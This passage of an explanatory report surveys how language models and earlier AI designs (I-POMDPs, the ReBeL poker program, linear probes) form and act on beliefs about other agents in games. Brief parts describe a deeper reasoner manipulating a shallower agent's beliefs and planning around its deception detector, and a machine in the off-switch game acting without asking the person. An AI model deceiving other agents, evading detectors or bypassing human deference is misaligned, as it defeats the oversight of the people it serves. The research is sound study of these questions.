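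The largest model also kept contributing when the prompt identified the last round, even though contributing could no longer influence anyone. Larger models from other families behave differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated across ten games that pit individual gain against the common good, including versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

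| Model | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In round 9 | In round 10, the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 2% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro's sudden change in the last round is consistent with a player that cooperates only while doing so can affect how others treat it. Affonso compares this behavior to the reputation models of the 1980s. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating, even though defection is more profitable in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever a player expects the other to do. Its cooperation may reflect a preference for fairness, as Affonso suggests, or a rule of copying the other player's last move.

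Copying would also explain why most of these models stopped cooperating after a defection. A model that copies reacts to the defection without forming a new belief about the player who defected. The results for the strongest models are fairly imprecise, because they played only against fixed programs and only once per combination of game and opponent.

Affonso's set includes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 tokens and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. A responder who cared only about tokens would accept any positive offer, so by backward induction the proposer should offer 1. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, compared with an average of 40 per cent in experiments with people, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. A generous offer may mean that the model expects the responder to reject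 a low one, or that it prefers an even split. Comparing the offer with the same model's offer when the recipient can't refuse would help to distinguish these explanations.

The set also contains Centipede games with six and ten moves, but Affonso combines their results with those of the guessing games and a money-request game into a single score for strategic depth. The scores range from 0.54 to 0.90 and do not show how a model interprets an opponent's decision to continue.

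### Choices after someone continues in a Centipede game

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, asked eight models to choose at every move of a six-move Centipede game. From move 2 on, the prompt stated that the players had continued at every earlier move, which backward induction rules out.

The last column below is calculated from the payoffs. It shows how likely the other player must be to continue before a selfish player gains by continuing now and stopping at their next turn.

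| Move | Who decides | Payoffs for stopping (A, B) | Required chance that the other continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 | 14% |
| 2 | B | 20, 60 | 33% |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 | 45% |
| 4 | B | 40, 120 | 54% |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 | No chance is high enough |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 | No chance is high enough |

If nobody stops, both players get 0 in one version of the game and 140 in the other. GPT-5.1 continued at every move of the version that ends with 140 each. Optimism about the other player could explain this up to move 4, but not at moves 5 and 6, where a selfish player always does better by stopping. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, almost always stopped from move 3 onwards.

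GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B chose to stop at most of the moves, which is the choice that backward induction leads to. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had less than a 23 per cent chance of answering every question in a test of the rules correctly, so their choices are poor evidence that they used backward induction.

Half of the prompts asked the models to predict what a human participant would choose, and the other half asked them to choose for themselves. The answers depended more on the model than on which question it received. The models' predictions of people therefore tended to resemble their own choices, unlike in Kim's experiment, where most models clearly distinguished people from AIs. One possible reason for the difference is that Saponara and colleagues switched reasoning off to read the models' probabilities from the first word of each answer.

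The predictions were also inaccurate. People's choices varied a good deal, and people responded to the prospect of an equal split at the end, while most models gave nearly the same answer every time in both versions. Saponara and colleagues then told the models how willing particular participants had been to share in an earlier task. This reduced the average error by 25 per cent in the version ending in 0 and by 36 per cent in the other. Even so, in the version ending in 0, a player who tossed a coin at every move would have matched people better than six of the eight models did.

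### Expectations after a surprise

Most of these experiments measure what a model expects at the start. Kim's prompts describe the opponents before anyone has moved, and Zhang and Sarkar's histories let a model estimate an opponent's level before the model chooses. Neither setup shows what the model would believe if the opponent then did something the model had thought impossible.

The prediction prompts in Saponara and colleagues' experiment come closest, because they asked what a person would do next after that person had already continued. Suppose a model is nearly certain that people stop at move 1, then reads that someone continued and is still nearly certain that this person will stop at move 3. That answer fits both belief in future rationality and forward induction, which agree in a Centipede game with payoffs like these, so it can't show which one the model uses.

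None of these studies elicits a model's expectations, shows it a move to which it gave almost no probability, and then elicits its expectations again in a game where the main positions conflict. The studies also predate or leave out the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

The outside-option game would allow such a test. An experimenter could first ask the model, in the role of the assistant, how likely the user is to come in. If the model gives this a very low probability, the experimenter would then announce that the user has come in, and offer the model bets on whether a table or prose is coming. The experimenter would then repeat the test with working alone worth 0.5 instead of 2. If the model reasons forward, it should be much more confident of a table when the user gave up 2 by coming in. If its confidence is the same in both cases, it is probably relying on something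 else, such as a general impression of what users prefer.

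## How AI systems represent beliefs about other agents

Bets reveal a model's expectations only through its choices. To inspect those expectations directly, a developer can build a system that stores explicit probabilities about other agents. Language models don't store probabilities this way, so researchers have to reconstruct the models' expectations from activity inside the trained network. The explicit designs are older, and they make it easier to see what a system does when another agent acts unexpectedly.

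### Interactive POMDPs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the best expected long-run payoff. In the usual example, one door hides a prize and another hides a tiger. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90 per cent sure where the tiger is.

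An ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) treats another agent's actions as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) introduces the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, in which the agent also has beliefs about which model describes the other agent. A model may be a simple rule, such as choosing every action with equal probability, or it may describe a rational agent with its own preferences and beliefs, including beliefs about the first agent. To keep this nesting finite, the framework assigns agents levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical environment, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models, and so on.

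After each move, the agent updates in three steps:

1. For each model, it calculates how likely the other agent was to take each action. A rational agent is equally likely to take any of its best actions and never takes the rest.
2. It gives more weight to models that predicted what it observed.
3. It works out what the other agent would have observed, and updates the beliefs inside each model too.

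*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains that, in the third step, one agent's update requires the other's, which requires the first agent's at a lower level, and so on down to level 0. The amount of computation grows quickly, and with ten models at each of three levels, the agent has to solve about 1,000 POMDPs.

If every model gives zero probability to what the agent observes, the update rule divides by zero. A designer can prevent this by including a model that acts at random, but the other models on the list then determine how the agent interprets a surprise. Suppose the assistant in the outside-option game gives 95 per cent to a rational user who expects prose and 5 per cent to one who acts at random. Only the random user plays In, so after In the assistant considers a table and prose equally likely, and picks prose. Now suppose the assistant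 gives 90 per cent to the rational user who expects prose, 5 per cent to the random user and 5 per cent to a rational user who expects a table. The user who expects a table always plays In, while the random one does so half the time. After In, the probability of a table is therefore 5/6, and the assistant picks a table, which is the forward-induction reply.

Later versions of the method need fewer computing resources. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the other agent with a simpler model in which every agent sees the full state, which avoids the steep rise in computation. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) stores separate probabilities for each of many other agents, so memory grows only in proportion to their number. Unless the designer adds correlations, an odd move by one agent does not directly change what the system believes about the rest. This resembles the independence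 condition that Asheim and Brunnschweiler studied, and it would be a poor assumption about several copies of the same AI model. The influence diagrams of Foxabbott and colleagues use a similar recursion but also let agents disagree about which game they are playing.

An I-POMDP agent can't correctly model an agent that reasons more deeply than it does. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby et al., 2024) studies how a deeper reasoner can exploit this. The agents in the paper follow the logit rule, so Bayes' rule always applies, but a deeper reasoner can still choose its actions so that a shallower one updates towards a false conclusion. The paper therefore gives the shallower agent a detector that compares the other agent's behaviour with what its models predict. If the two differ too much, the shallower agent stops relying on those models and switches to a defensive policy, such as quitting the game at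 some loss to itself. In two repeated games, this led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation.

Unlike common initial belief in rationality, the detector gives the system a definite rule for when to stop trusting its model of the other agent. Alon and colleagues concede that a deeper reasoner can also plan around the detector, though with less freedom to exploit the system. They add that an oversensitive detector would find deception where there is none. An assistant with such a detector might become defensive towards a user who was only confused.

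### Poker programs that compute over beliefs

Poker players see every bet but not each other's cards. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) presents ReBeL, a program that stores a "public belief state". This state gives the probability of every hand each player might hold, based on what all players have seen. In Texas hold'em, there are 1,326 possible two-card hands per player.

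ReBeL updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, assuming that all players know each other's policies. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally likely, and a player's policy is to bet with 80 per cent of strong hands and 20 per cent of weak ones. After a bet, the probability that the player has a strong hand is 80 per cent. Because all the players can do this calculation, ReBeL doesn't need nested models of what each thinks the others believe. It learns the value of different belief states by playing against itself, and before each move it searches ahead from the current belief state.

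Real opponents don't reveal their policies, and relying on a guess about them can lead to losses. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) uses the term "unsafe" for the obvious approach of assuming that both sides have so far followed the program's precomputed strategy. It illustrates the danger with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double from 1 to 2 whenever somebody plays scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Suppose player 2 calculates that player 1 plays rock 40.01 per cent of the time and paper 39.99 per cent. Player 2's best reply is then to always play paper, for an expected gain of 0.0001. But a player 1 who foresees this will play scissors and win 2.

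*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives an example in which the problem arises even though the beliefs come from an exactly optimal strategy, so small errors in the calculation are not the main cause. In the example, every policy is a best reply in the rest of the game, including those that an opponent could exploit in the game as a whole. ReBeL avoids the problem by picking a random step of its search and assuming that all players follow the policy it had reached at that step. Brown and colleagues prove that, with an accurate value network and enough search, ReBeL's average play is then close to an equilibrium, whatever the opponent's policy. Over 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, a top professional, ReBeL won about 0.165 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets.

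ReBeL has three ways of preparing for moves that its own policy would not make:

- During training, one player moves at random a quarter of the time, so the program learns about positions it would otherwise never see.
- If an opponent bets an amount that is not on its short list of bet sizes, it adds that bet to the part of the game it is solving.
- If a hand has probability zero in some position, it values the hand by the best that a player could do with it there.

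None of these determines what to believe after a bet that the assumed policy never makes with any hand. This gap matters less in poker than elsewhere. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does, so misreading an odd bet does little harm as long as the program's overall play stays close to equilibrium. The outside-option game has no such guarantee. If the assistant misreads In, both it and the user may end up with 0. ReBeL's theoretical guarantees cover only two-player zero-sum games.

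Both designs let a developer read the system's beliefs and check that its actions follow from them, but both require someone to list the possibilities in advance. Brown and colleagues say that ReBeL's approach is impractical for games such as reconnaissance chess, in which the players have little information in common. An open-ended conversation would be even harder to handle this way.

### Reading beliefs out of a language model

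*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for beliefs about other players inside three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models, all well behind the best current ones, played three kinds of game.

| Game | What the model sees | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with two actions per player | The payoffs and all past moves | How often the opponent plays each action |
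| Generalized Kuhn Poker (three players, 20 cards) | Its own card and the betting | The other players' cards |
| The Chameleon (four players) | One-word clues about a secret word | Which player doesn't know the word or, for that player, the word itself |

As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to predict something, such as the probability that the opponent will play A. Sobotka and colleagues read the hidden state just before the model chose its action. They fitted the probe's weights on games where they knew the right answer, without changing the model, and then tested the probe on other games. They also asked the model directly what it believed.

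The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five quantities tested. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the probes were trained on labelled examples (about 2,600 in the repeated games), while the models had no practice at stating their beliefs.

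Accuracy fell when the models had to combine several inferences. In one test, the opponent was one of two types, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Steps | What identifying the type requires | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match past moves to one of two stated strategies | Above 75% for the larger models |
| 2 | Do the same with separate strategies for red and blue rounds | Below 65% |
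| 3 | Work out each type's equilibrium strategy from its payoffs, then match | No better than with two steps, and sometimes near 50% |

The tasks also differ in other ways, so the number of steps may not explain the whole decline. A nonlinear probe showed the same pattern, which suggests that the models had not simply stored the answer in a form that a linear probe would miss.

Sobotka and colleagues also compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. In one of their prompts, the first type plays A with probability 0.28 and the second with probability 0.63, so each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25. The correlation between the decoded changes and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games, and by turn 3 of the other two. Llama's changes were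 about the right size early on but too small later.

An assistant with this weakness would underreact to new evidence late in a long interaction. It might also give too little weight to the opponent's moves in the middle. The probes recovered the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's hidden states more easily than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and defecting in between.

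Both types in the example play both actions with positive probability, so these tests concern updating and don't show how a model revises its beliefs after a move it had ruled out.

### From beliefs to actions

In the repeated games, a best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play about 95 per cent of the time. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a best reply to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34, while a best reply to its decoded beliefs would have scored about 97.

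The 95 per cent figure is less striking than it sounds, because a model that gives the better action a probability of 0.99 still does slightly worse than a rule that always picks it. But the average shortfall was large, and Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they counted only each model's most likely action. The models would also have earned more by playing best replies to their own stated beliefs.

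To test whether the decoded beliefs influence actions, the researchers altered the hidden states in the direction the probe had found, so that they represented a different opponent. In about 70 per cent of trials in the repeated games, the model's choices moved towards those it made when it actually faced such an opponent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance.

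Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. A model can therefore respond to a stated belief and still fail to work out the best reply to it.

Part of the problem was that Llama was biased towards the letter A. It often gave the best reply a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. The bias towards A remained after the researchers swapped the labels, so Llama was responding to the letter rather than to the action's place in the list. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not remove it.

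### What a probe can establish

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The probe could also be doing the inference itself. To test for this second problem, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple formula on the raw facts in the prompt. The formula did no better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, so the model must have done some of that inference. But the formula was almost as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which requires little more than counting past moves.

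The 95 per cent result concerns the opponent's strategy. It is good evidence that the models played worse than a simple program that counts moves and compares average payoffs, but weaker evidence that they formed a belief and then failed to act on it.

The steering results may mean that the model holds the decoded belief but converts it into actions badly, or that it bases its choices on a broader representation that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues count both cases as a gap between belief and action, because they define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover when the model chooses. If beliefs are instead the probabilities that guide an agent's choices, an estimate that the model never uses is not one of its beliefs.

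A model can also act well without a belief that a probe can find. In the version of the three-step test where the opponent's type was hardest to decode, Llama chose the best reply 94 per cent of the time and Qwen3 86 per cent. The models may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without working out the type. A developer therefore can't infer from a poor probe result that a model will choose badly.

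### Stronger models

Sobotka and colleagues could test only the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because companies do not give outside researchers access to the hidden states of closed models. In games with two actions, the best reply to its stated belief would have earned GPT-5.4 mini more in only 8.5 per cent of trials, compared with 28.1 per cent in games with three actions.

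GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in writing before they answered. Their stated beliefs were more accurate in almost every test, they drifted from Bayes' rule more slowly, and they showed little preference for particular letters. They also did better with two reasoning steps than with one, possibly because the extra strategies gave them more evidence about the opponent's type.

The 95 per cent figure therefore describes older open-weight models that had to answer with a single letter, and should not be generalised to all language models. But Zhang and Sarkar still found a similar gap between expectations and actions in tests that included a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Written reasoning seems to narrow the gap, although Sobotka and colleagues caution that a model's account of its beliefs can be plausible without reflecting how it made its choice.

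### When beliefs cannot justify actions

A strategy is sequentially rational only relative to the beliefs that make it best. Suppose that after In, the assistant correctly gives a table a probability of 0.9, which makes a table its better choice, but it picks whichever option is labelled A. If prose is labelled A, the assistant picks prose, and its accurate belief doesn't justify that choice. If the table is labelled A, the assistant makes the right choice, but it would also pick the table at a probability of 0.5, when prose would be better.

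Inferring the assistant's beliefs from its choices doesn't solve the problem. If an assistant changes formats when somebody swaps the labels, both choices can be best only if its belief is exactly at the threshold of 3/4. A small change in the payoffs would rule out even that explanation.

Developers can test for this by changing the evidence until the belief should cross the threshold and checking whether the action changes too. They can then swap the labels and check whether the action stays the same. They could also have ordinary software calculate the best reply to the model's stated belief, much as Kang's program did. The action would then follow from the belief, but this works only where somebody can write down the options and payoffs.

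The same problem affects deference in the off-switch game. A probe might show that the machine's network contains an accurate estimate of the person's judgement, but the machine may still act without asking.
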